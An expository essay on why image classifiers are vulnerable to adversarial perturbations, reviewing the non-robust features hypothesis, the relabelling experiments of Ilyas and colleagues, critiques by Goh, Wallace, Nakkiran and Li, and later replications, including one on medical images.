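The weak-pixel model treats each pixel's random variation as independent, but in a real photograph neighbouring pixels mostly brighten and darken together. Averaging doesn't cancel the variation that pixels share. If the variation of any two weak pixels had a correlation of just 0.1, the average's standard deviation would rise from 0.01 to about 0.32. Its accuracy would drop from 99.9% to about 54%, so an adversary would have little correlation left to reverse.

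Shared variation stops being a problem if the faint signal alternates, so that half the weak pixels lean towards the label by 0.03 and the other half lean away from it by 0.03. Subtracting the average of the second half from the average of the first cancels the shared variation, because it affects both halves equally. Halving the result keeps the weights adding up to 1 in absolute size and leaves a signal of 0.03 with a standard deviation of about 0.0095, which again gives 99.9% accuracy and a flip point of 0.03. So in data where neighbouring pixels vary together, we should expect the useful, non-robust combinations to be differences between pixels, meaning fine detail, more than overall brightness.

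Changing just two pixels can also be enough to reverse a correlation. In another invented collection, planes and trucks were photographed with different cameras, each of which leaves a slight flaw in a corner of blank sky. In plane pictures, one pixel value there exceeds its neighbour by 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale three times out of four, and by 1 or 3 steps otherwise. In truck pictures, it falls short of its neighbour by the same amounts. The two values can be anything from 100 to 250, depending on the weather, but their difference is always positive for planes and negative for trucks. The difference has a mean of +2 for planes and −2 for trucks, a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and a usefulness of 0.97.

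With weights of 1 and −1, the dual norm for an ℓ∞ budget is 2, and the flip point is one step. At a budget of two steps, an adversary lowers one value by 2 and raises the other by 2, and the usefulness becomes −0.97. The feature is useful without any averaging because it lies along a direction in which the pictures hardly vary, so even a gap of two steps stands out. It is fragile because two steps is well within the budget.

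Random noise is much more likely to reverse this feature than the average of 10,000 pixels. If each of the two values moves two steps in a random direction, both will move the harmful way a quarter of the time, and the feature will then have the wrong sign. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that, for a linear classifier with weights $a$, the random noise needed to change the answer is larger than the worst-case perturbation under the ℓ∞ norm by a factor of $\|a\|_1/\|a\|_2$, up to constants. This factor is 100 for 10,000 equal weights but only 1.4 for the pair of pixels, so random noise is nearly harmless only to features that combine many pixels.

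The formula also explains why the fine-detail directions were the least robust in Goh's test on trucks and frogs. Each of his directions has length 1, so $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the amount of variation along it. Under an ℓ2 budget, the slope is one divided by that amount. Photographs vary little in their finest detail, so the slope is steep there.

### Two ways to measure distance

Ilyas and colleagues put both situations into one model. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in *d* dimensions,

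$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\ \Sigma_*) ,$$

where the two clouds have their centres at $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$ and share the covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$. A learner estimates the centre and the covariance by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. It then labels a new point according to the cloud that makes it more likely, which comes down to the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

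This is again a weighted sum, with weights $a = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ amounts to dividing by the variance, so a direction in which the data vary little gets a large weight. For example, if the class centres are at ±1 with a standard deviation of 1 in one coordinate, and at ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02 in another, the weights are 1 and 250. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84% of the time, and its score flips at an ℓ2 budget of 1. Adding the second coordinate reduces its errors to fewer than one in a million, but its score then flips at a budget of about 0.10.

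Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The classifier's learned covariance defines the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations apart two points are in each direction. The adversary's budget limits the ordinary ℓ2 distance. A step of 0.1 along the narrow coordinate is tiny in ℓ2 distance but covers five standard deviations.

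Their Theorem 1 measures the damage. It replaces the fixed budget with a price: the adversary raises the loss as far as possible while paying *C* times the size of δ. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which grows as a point becomes less probable under the cloud for its true label. Provided $C \ge 1/\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma_*)$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in any direction, the increase in the loss is

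$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\Theta) - \mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\cdot\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d .$$

Θ stands for the learned centre and covariance, *I* is the identity matrix, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The theorem as printed penalises the norm of δ, but the formula follows if the square of the norm is penalised instead. For a fixed total variance *k*, the damage is smallest when $\Sigma_* = \frac{k}{d} I$, which means the data vary equally in every direction and the two metrics agree up to scale.

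The formula is less forbidding in coordinates that vary independently. A coordinate with variance *v* contributes

$$\Big(\frac{Cv}{Cv-1}\Big)^2 - 1 .$$

When *C* is 10 and two coordinates each have a variance of 1, the total damage is 0.47. If their variances are 1.8 and 0.2 instead, which add up to the same total, the damage is 3.12, and the coordinate with the smaller variance accounts for 3.00 of that.

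Ilyas and colleagues write that vulnerability arises "exactly" from the misalignment of the two metrics, which is a bit too strong. When the variances are equal, the metrics agree perfectly and the damage is still 0.47, so misalignment explains only the excess over that minimum. The formula also omits the gap between the classes, $\mu_*$. The loss depends only on how badly a point fits its own class, so the worst perturbation pushes the point further from its class's centre in whichever direction it already deviates, which may not be towards the other class. The theorem therefore describes sensitivity along narrow directions in general, and finding out whether a feature's sign flips still requires comparing the gap with the budget, as in Goh's formula. Later theorems in the same paper describe how adversarial training changes the learned covariance.

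### From weighted sums to networks

A deep network is not a weighted sum of pixel values, but near any given image it behaves roughly like one. Write *L* for the loss and ∇*L* for its gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L\cdot\delta ,$$

and by the same argument as before, the worst perturbation within the budget raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|_*$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state this as a lemma. The gradient has taken the place of the weights *a*. The main difference is that *a* is the same for every image, whereas the gradient changes from one picture to the next, so an attacker has to compute a new pattern each time.

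Goodfellow and colleagues had made the argument in 2014. They thought adversarial perturbations work because deep networks are too linear, whereas a common view blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Engineers build networks largely out of linear pieces because those are easier to train, but small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output. Their simplest test used logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a curve to get a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A quarter of the full range is a big change for a photograph, but the digits are practically black and white and stay readable. Because this model's score is linear, no other change of at most 0.25 per pixel could shift the score further.

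The same step, computed from the gradient, fooled a deep network on 89.4% of digits. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the network's score for each class. The scores formed straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. They also gave images that had fooled the deep network to two shallow models. A linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network on 84.6% of the images it also misclassified. A radial basis function network, which responds only near certain stored points and is far from linear, did so on 54.3% of the images it misclassified. This is decent evidence that much, though not all, of the deep network's behaviour under attack matches that of a linear classifier.

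Their estimate of how vulnerability grows with image size turned out to be too high. If the average weight has size *m* and there are *n* inputs, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation changes the sum by ε*mn*, which seems to grow in proportion to *n*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks with more inputs are usually set up with smaller weights, in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the change grows only as √*n*. They prove that this holds before training for nearly all common architectures. In experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after both standard and adversarial training, and faded when they penalised large gradients strongly enough. They also found that the last few points of standard accuracy came with a considerable increase in the gradients.

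Simon-Gabriel and colleagues draw a different conclusion from this than the weak-pixel model suggests. They argue that higher resolution should make images easier to classify, and that the correlation between pixels grows with resolution, so the classifiers are probably at fault, not the images. The two accounts are compatible. An untrained network has learned nothing about labels, yet its gradients already grow with image size, so some sensitivity comes from the architecture. Training can then add sensitivity in the directions that predict the label. Only this second kind involves useful features, and the two kinds can't be distinguished by the size of the gradient alone.

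### Random and worst-case noise in real networks

The √*d* gap between random and aligned noise carries over to networks surprisingly well. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) separated the two kinds of noise theoretically for linear and quadratic classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the result to any classifier whose decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes from one class to another, is flat enough. In *d* dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction that leads straight to the boundary. Only about 1/√*d* of a random step's length points toward the boundary, so random noise must be about √*d* times as large as aligned noise to reach it.

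They also studied a mixture of the two, in which the adversary looks for the worst perturbation within a random set of *m* directions. The distance to the boundary is then about √(*d*/*m*) times the minimum. With 1% of the directions, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times as large as the smallest one that works, which may still be too faint to see. Fawzi and colleagues measured this ratio on four networks, two of them trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. Even at 1% of the directions, the average was within 10% of the prediction.

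In one demonstration, they built the perturbation only from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random. The result looked identical to the original photograph, but the network labelled it "pineapple". In another, they used different perturbations to change the network's label from "cauliflower" to "artichoke". The random noise needed to do this was plainly visible, because √*d* is about 400 for that network. The noise was much harder to see when they used the worst combination of ten random directions.

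Franceschi and colleagues extended the analysis to other norms, including ℓ∞, and applied it to rounding. Rounding an image to fewer brightness levels adds an error to each pixel that behaves much like random noise. They predicted how coarse the rounding could be before VGG-19, an ImageNet network, changed its classification, and the prediction held up well on 8,000 images. Most images kept their label with as few as 3 bits, or eight levels instead of 256. Rounding that coarse shifts many values by more than 8 steps and visibly damages the picture. By contrast, Redgrave and Czajka found that an aligned change of a single step was enough to ruin a standard network's accuracy on bird photographs.

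### Where the linear account runs out

If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, a single gradient-sign step would be the worst ℓ∞ perturbation, and repeating it would gain nothing. In practice PGD, which repeats the step, is clearly stronger. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, cite this as a sign that the curvature of the loss matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that their formula is exact only for infinitely small perturbations and that higher-order terms could dominate for larger ones. In their experiments, though, the linear term was the main one, and penalising the gradient also helped against repeated attacks. So the linear formula seems to give the right order of magnitude and dependence on image size, but it can miss the worst perturbation.

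In newer theoretical work, *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) also argues that a network trained on labels should remain sensitive to changes in any fine detail that helps predict those labels in the training data, even if the detail is irrelevant to the task. Networks trained on the same data would then be sensitive to some of the same changes, which would partly explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. The paper presents this as a contributing factor, not the only cause.

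The neural tangent kernel that Tsilivis and Kempe used is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Cagnetta and colleagues say its relevance to practical networks is an open question. In practical networks, the kernel changes rapidly early in training and then mainly in scale. They suggest that a kernel measured after a few rounds of training might describe the final network better than the infinite-width one.

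Salvatore and colleagues propose a different explanation and note that the field has reached no consensus. They consider the set of all inputs that a network classifies as, for example, a cat with at least 90% probability, and estimate how many dimensions that set has. To sample it, they start from random static and adjust the pixels until the network is confident. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of any one class have roughly 10 to 20, depending on the estimation method. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole input space passes close to every image, so there should be a short path from any picture to "cat". Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't account for this, because robust networks shrink the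 whole set instead of only ignoring particular features.

A correlation across 18 networks doesn't establish that lowering the dimension makes a network robust. Any linear classifier assigns half of the input space to each class, and each half has as many dimensions as the whole space. Yet in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the linear classifier that looks only at the strong pixel keeps its 95% accuracy at every budget below 1. High dimension is therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile.

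## Evidence that reversed features carry real information about the label

The definitions and the arithmetic don't show whether networks trained on photographs rely on useful features that a tiny perturbation can reverse. A perturbation might instead exploit a quirk of one network that has nothing to do with how dogs differ from ships. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered the images or labels of a training set, trained new networks on it, and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If a new network does well on these photographs when the only useful thing it could have learned is what the perturbations changed, then the perturbations must have changed something that predicts the label.

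### Filtering out the fragile features

The first experiment tests whether standard training gives a robust network once the fragile features stop being useful. Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They filtered CIFAR-10 as follows.

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
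2. Take a training image *x* with label *y*, and record *g(x)*, the list of numbers in the network's last layer before the final weighted sum.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label, as a starting point.
4. Adjust the pixels of this second image by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps of length 0.1, until its list is as close as possible to *g(x)*. Keep every value between 0 and 1, but set no limit on the total change.
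5. Save the result with the label *y*, and repeat for every image in the training set.
6. Train a new network on the saved images by standard training, and test it on the original test images.

The random starting image has its own features, but they don't predict *y* on average because the image is unrelated to *y*. This assumes that step 4 doesn't change features the adversarially trained network doesn't use. The finished images, which Ilyas and colleagues call robustified, look like the class they are labelled with.

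The control experiment followed the same procedure but used an ordinary network in step 1. The control images mostly still look like their starting images, so their labels seem wrong to a person.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
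| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The robustified set and the control differ only in which network supplied *g*, so the copying procedure can't have made the third network robust. Ilyas and colleagues got the same pattern when the new network had a different architecture from the first, so the images probably don't just encode the first network's weights.

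The new network's robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 was still about two fifths lower than with adversarial training. It was 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on robustified test images, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. The first drop reflects a failure to generalise, which is common in networks, and the second reflects the mismatch between robustified images and real ones. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered accuracy on the ordinary test images by no more than two percentage points.

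### How robust is the robustified network?

Li and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, which is harder to withstand than PGD alone. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 they measured a robust accuracy of 18.93%, not far below the original 21.85%, so a weak attack doesn't explain the original result. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, however, robust accuracy was only about 12%. It also depended heavily on routine training choices. In the ℓ2 test it was 8.24% without random flipping, cropping or recolouring of the training images, and 20.76% with all three.

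In the January 2026 replication by Crawford and colleagues, the effect disappeared when the noise budget increased. At an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, a network trained on robustified images kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% after standard training on the originals and 83.2% after adversarial training. At 8/255, adversarial training gave 61.6%, while the robustified set gave 2.0%, the same as the control set. Giving the same answer for every image would score 10%. These figures may overstate robustness, because the attack aimed at one chosen wrong class per image and could miss an easier route to another.

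Li and colleagues conclude from the gap that robust features alone can't make a network robust, and that some of the vulnerability comes from the model rather than the data. Crawford and colleagues think the network trained on robustified images had gone back to using non-robust features. Most of the perturbations that fooled it at 8/255 also changed the predictions of separately trained networks, which suggests that they altered patterns the networks share. Crawford and colleagues then used this network as the filter for a second robustified set. The new images looked like their starting images, as in the control, rather than the classes on their labels.

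That comparison was made by eye, but the explanation is plausible. If a robust feature consists of many fragile parts, a robustified picture still contains those parts, and nothing in standard training favours combining them in the robust way. So the first experiment doesn't cleanly remove non-robust features, although its name suggests it does. It still shows that changing only the training images can make a model from standard training much more robust to small perturbations.

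The control set suggests that images can carry information about the label apart from their visible content, since a network trained on it reached 87.68% accuracy even though what the images visibly showed mostly disagreed with their labels. But step 4 doesn't limit how much the pixels can change, so the result doesn't show what information a small change can carry.

### Wrong labels, right answers

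The second experiment does limit the change. It also has a short recipe.

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 by standard training.
2. Give each training image a target class *t*. For the random set, draw *t* at random from the ten classes. For the fixed set, take the next class in the list, so that every dog becomes a "frog", every frog a "horse", and every truck, at the end of the list, an "airplane".
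3. Perturb the image with 100 steps of PGD so that the network assigns it to *t*, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
4. Save the perturbed image with the label *t*.
5. Train a new network on the saved images by standard training, and test it on ordinary test images with their true labels.

A budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. A person looking through the fixed set would see ordinary dogs labelled "frog" and ordinary ships labelled "truck".

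Ilyas and colleagues did the same with larger photographs from restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine groups (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect). They used a noise budget of 3, or roughly two steps per value for a 224 × 224 picture.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
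| Random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network would have scored about that if the first network's weak spots had been only quirks of that network, because learning those quirks wouldn't have helped it classify ordinary photographs. Chance patterns in the training images can't explain the result either, because the test images weren't used in training. Ilyas and colleagues also tried a second CIFAR-10 test set, which other researchers collected later, and measured 55% accuracy after training on the random set and 44% after training on the fixed one.

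The 64.4% accuracy on restricted ImageNet is better evidence than a comparison with always answering "dog" suggests. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups, so a program that always answers "dog" scores about 58% if each class has the same number of test images. But the new network could not have learned to do this from the fixed set, where the dogs are labelled as the next group, "cat". A network that had learned only which label was most common would answer "cat" every time and score under 3%. The CIFAR-10 result is still easier to interpret.

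### Why the fixed set is the harder test

A classifier trained on the random set might still learn from robust features. A perturbation towards "frog" may also slightly strengthen robust, visible signs of a frog, perhaps by adding a little green. This would normally be too faint to matter, but the visible content of the pictures in the random set has no relation to the labels, so even a faint hint might be worth learning.

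An invented two-class example shows how the two sets differ. A robust feature has a usefulness of 0.8, and a perturbation can move its score by at most 0.1. A non-robust feature has a usefulness of 0.6, and a perturbation can move its score by 1. In the random set, the original pictures have no correlation with the new labels, so any correlation comes from the perturbation. In the fixed set, every image gets the opposite label, so the features start with a usefulness of −0.8 and −0.6, and the perturbation's shift is added to these values.

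| Feature | Correlation with the true label, original images | With the new label, random set | With the new label, fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.8 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 |
| Non-robust | 0.6 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

Suppose a learner weights each feature by its correlation with the new label. After training on the random set, both weights are positive and both features help on ordinary images. After training on the fixed set, the robust feature has a weight of −0.7 and pushes the score towards the wrong class. On ordinary images, the score's average agreement with the true label is then −0.7 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.32, so this learner would do worse than chance. A learner trained on the fixed set can reach high accuracy only if the non-robust features outweigh the robust ones that favour the wrong class.

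In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how well a classifier could learn from the relabelled sets using only robust features. He took the ten weighted sums of pixels that an adversarially trained linear classifier uses for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Because the sums are linear, he could verify their robustness exactly, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on each relabelled set, using only these ten sums as inputs. On ordinary test images, the classifier trained on the random set scored 23.5%, and the one trained on the fixed set scored 6.81%.

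Goh describes the 23.5% as "out of 88%", which seems to be a slip. He worked with CIFAR-10, where the random set gave 63.3%. The 88% matches the restricted ImageNet figure of 87.9%, while his 44% for the fixed set is the CIFAR-10 figure. If we subtract the 10% that guessing would give from both 23.5% and 63.3%, leakage could explain 13.5 of the remaining 53.3 points, or about a quarter.

He calls this a weak lower bound, since a deep network could use robust features that a linear one can't. But the estimate could also be too high. The budget he verified was half the one Ilyas and colleagues used to perturb the images, so some of his features may not be robust at the full budget. And the fact that a linear classifier can use these features doesn't prove that the deep network did. Still, the random set is clearly contaminated. The fixed set shows no sign of contamination, because 6.81% is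 below chance, as expected if the robust features are associated with the wrong class.

To see which kind of feature the network relied on, Ilyas and colleagues tested the network trained on the fixed set a second time, counting an answer as correct if it was the *next* class in the list. A network that had learned from visible content would call a dog a "frog" and score well. This one scored 16.2%, compared with 43.7% on the true labels. When they built the fixed set with an adversarially trained network instead, the network trained on that set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Perturbations of the same size could not move the adversarially trained network's answers to the target class, so the network trained on the resulting images learned what a person would have learned from the mislabelled pictures.

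The random set built with the adversarially trained network gave 25.2% accuracy. This is low but well above guessing, and it fits Goh's finding that small perturbations can carry some robust information when nothing else in the picture competes with it.

Other researchers have repeated the main result several times. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran both began as sceptics, wrote their own versions of the experiment and got it to work. Nakkiran found it easy to reproduce under many settings, with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with the random set and 33.4% with the fixed set, which is ten points below the original result but more than three times chance.

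### Learning from a network's mistakes

Each perturbed picture in these sets carries the label that a trained network gives it, and that network learned from correct labels. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that a new network trained on these pictures is just recovering what the old one had learned. Training one network to imitate another is called distillation.

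Wallace made the point without perturbing any images. He trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then ran it on all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, using its wrong predictions as their labels. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test images.

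In a second demonstration, Wallace trained a network on handwritten digits and used it to label photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on those photographs and labels then classified handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. The experiment works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying the old network's weights and must be learning the features that the old network used. A half-trained network might connect green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a meadow "frog". A new network trained on such mistakes learns that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is a crude but real regularity.

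I find the reply convincing for Wallace's own experiments, but the fixed and random sets answer his claim that the perturbations are unnecessary more directly. In his set, each label came from the old network's output for that picture, so the pairing of pictures with labels contains information about what the network had learned. In the fixed set, the label depends only on the true class, so every dog is labelled "frog" whatever the old network's output. Without perturbations, a new network trained on the fixed set would learn to give the next class every time and would get almost all the true labels wrong. A network trained on the random set without perturbations would learn nothing. So whatever the new networks learned about the true classes must have come through the perturbations.

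Distillation can pass on what a network has memorised, so agreement with that network's training labels is weak evidence of a real feature. In his smallest example, Wallace scattered 32 points on a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network to memorise them. A second network, trained only on perturbed points labelled with the first network's wrong answers, recovered 23 of the 32 original labels. Because those labels were random, the second network had recovered what the first had memorised rather than a pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy on new photographs, which memorising accidental details of the training data would not improve.

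Nor does consistent labelling by a trained network always suffice. Nakkiran made perturbations that fool one network and teach a new one almost nothing.

### Networks that learn the same things

If two networks rely on the same non-robust feature, a perturbation that reverses it for one should reverse it for the other. This would explain why perturbations transfer between networks. It also implies that an architecture that easily learns the patterns hidden in the fixed set should be easy to fool with perturbations made for the network that produced the set.

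Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make a fixed training set, trained five architectures on it, and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also gave each architecture standard training on the original data and measured how often perturbations made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that reached higher test accuracy after training on the fixed set were also fooled more often. The relation held when the researchers counted only the cases where the tested network gave the intended wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations to the plot of accuracy against transfer, and the new results fell on the same line.

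Five architectures is a small sample, and networks designed like a ResNet-50 might share its weaknesses and also learn its perturbations easily, whatever the photographs contain. Li and colleagues, who meant to criticise the theory, found some evidence against this explanation. Perturbations transferred well between three quite different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the *same* architecture when one had been trained with labels and the other without. The training task therefore seems to matter more for transfer than the architecture.

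Li and colleagues argue that real features should be useful however a network learns, and on CIFAR-10 their comparison favoured robust features by 79% to 31%. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. In the worst of the four learning methods, robust features kept 67% of the original accuracy and non-robust ones kept only 7.4%. (Their summary gives 13.4% for the non-robust features, which doesn't account for this lower result.) The 7.4% came from contrastive learning, in which a network sees two altered copies of each picture and learns to give them similar outputs. When the network learned from labels, the non-robust features kept 64.5%.

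They also did the reverse, extracting non-robust features from a network trained by contrastive learning on CIFAR-10 and using them to train new networks. The new networks reached 60.02% accuracy when trained with contrastive learning, but only 18.71% when trained with labels and no more than 13.66% with the two other methods, which reconstruct hidden patches or remove noise. So each training method seems to have its own non-robust features.

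The separation isn't complete. Perturbations that disrupted the contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%, while perturbations aimed at the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. After Li and colleagues removed most of the differences between the two kinds of attack, accuracy under the contrastive perturbations fell to 33.20%.

Non-robust features differ in an important way from backdoors, to which they have been compared. A backdoor is a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures so that a network will connect it with a label. It predicts the label only where someone has put it, whereas the patterns in the relabelled sets predict the labels of untouched photographs. Given the findings of Li and colleagues, these patterns are useful to a network that learns to predict these labels, but perhaps to no other kind.

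### Tissue slides and chest X-rays

Nearly all of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it could reflect a quirk in how people collected those photographs. In April 2026, Mouton and colleagues tried the random version on five sets of medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT slices and ultrasound scans.

They shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels and trained a 16-layer network on each set. They then took the training images that this network classified correctly and perturbed copies of them towards random target classes, using 100 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They trained a new network of the same design on the copies and tested it on the untouched test images. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so that favouring a common diagnosis would not raise a network's score.

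The new networks scored well above chance on all five sets. On the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, the new network scored 59.24%, compared with 88.55% for a network trained normally and 76.08% for one trained adversarially. On the chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pneumonia and guessing gives 50%, the new network scored 81.62%, about two points below the adversarially trained one. Doubling the budget to 8/255 changed individual scores but not the overall pattern.

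These patterns were also fragile in other ways. Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on copies of the test images with blur, noise, altered contrast or heavy compression. On the tissue slides, the normally trained network's accuracy fell to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained network still reached 45.78%. The networks trained only on relabelled images mostly fell about as steeply as the normally trained ones, usually to slightly above chance, but the one trained on relabelled X-rays still did well. So most of these patterns carry information about the diagnosis only when the images come from the same kind of source and are in the same condition.

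Mouton and colleagues didn't build a fixed set, so some of the accuracy on the tissue slides may come from leaked robust features, as in Goh's test. Leakage is probably less of a problem for the X-ray result. Their description implies that the target always differs from the true class, and with only two classes this means that every healthy lung is labelled "pneumonia" and every diseased one "normal", as in a fixed set. The visible signs of disease would then always have been paired with the wrong label in training, yet the new network still classified about four in five images correctly.

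## Errors that do not come from patterns in the data

In the relabelling experiments, new networks learned about real photographs from perturbations that PGD had made, so those perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the label. Other successful perturbations might instead exploit a bug, an error peculiar to one trained network, without changing any predictive pattern in the picture. Such perturbations should fool the network they were made for but fail on other networks, and a new network trained on them should learn nothing about real photographs.

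### Fooling one network and no other

Nakkiran set out to make such perturbations. When PGD turns a dog into a "plane", it moves the pixels in whatever direction raises the network's score for "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so PGD may well make the dog a little bluer, and blueness really does predict planes. To filter out changes like this, Nakkiran trained the network to be attacked, an 18-layer ResNet, and then ten more networks of the same design from different random starts. Each step of the new attack lowers the sum

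$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y) .$$

*L* is the loss. Lowering the left-hand term pushes the attacked network *f* towards the wrong class, while lowering the right-hand term keeps the ten other networks $f_i$ predicting the true label *y*. Making the dog bluer would lower the left-hand term but raise the right-hand one, because blue also pushes the ten networks towards "plane".

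Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network that had not been used to make them, counting a success only if the network predicted the intended wrong class. The budgets were 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-class relabelling experiment, in which every dog is relabelled "frog", with both kinds of perturbation. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of the networks trained on those relabelled images.

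| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations almost always fool the network they were designed to attack, but almost never fool other networks. A network trained on the perturbed images with their incorrect labels learns to apply those labels to the visible objects, as a person would. For example, it learns to label dogs as frogs.

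The 2.5% is well below the 10% that guessing would give only because a network that reliably answers with the next class gets nearly every true label wrong. The visible content of the pictures could also have masked a faint signal in the perturbations. To prevent this, Crawford and colleagues gave each image a random wrong class, so that the visible content no longer predicted the label. A network trained on Nakkiran-style perturbations then scored 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD, so the Nakkiran-style perturbations contained practically nothing to learn.

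These perturbations may contain more than the attacked network's quirks, since the right-hand term also rewards any change that raises the other ten networks' scores for "dog". This doesn't weaken the result, because extra evidence for "dog" can't make the attacked network classify the image as "plane".

Bugs are also more fragile than ordinary adversarial perturbations. Crawford and colleagues made both kinds at a budget of 16/255, then applied the small random changes they had used in training (mirror flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts). Images with ordinary PGD perturbations kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Those with bugs kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. The researchers note that this check works only if the network saw such changes in training, and that it depends on how strong the changes were.

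### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset that contains no fragile patterns, at least under any definition that depends only on the data. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. One label in ten is wrong. No feature predicts the label better than brightness, and a linear classifier that uses brightness gives the same answer under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.9.

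Nakkiran trained an 18-layer ResNet on 10,000 of these squares until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image, although the simple brightness rule withstands one ninety times as large.

The network was still robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran's explanation is that it learns the brightness rule early and spends the rest of training fitting the labels that break it. To fit them, it has to classify a particular white square as black and others that differ from it only by faint noise as white, so its output must change steeply over tiny distances.

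The effect requires pixel noise as well as wrong labels. Without the noise, all the white squares would be identical, so any classifier would give them all the same answer.

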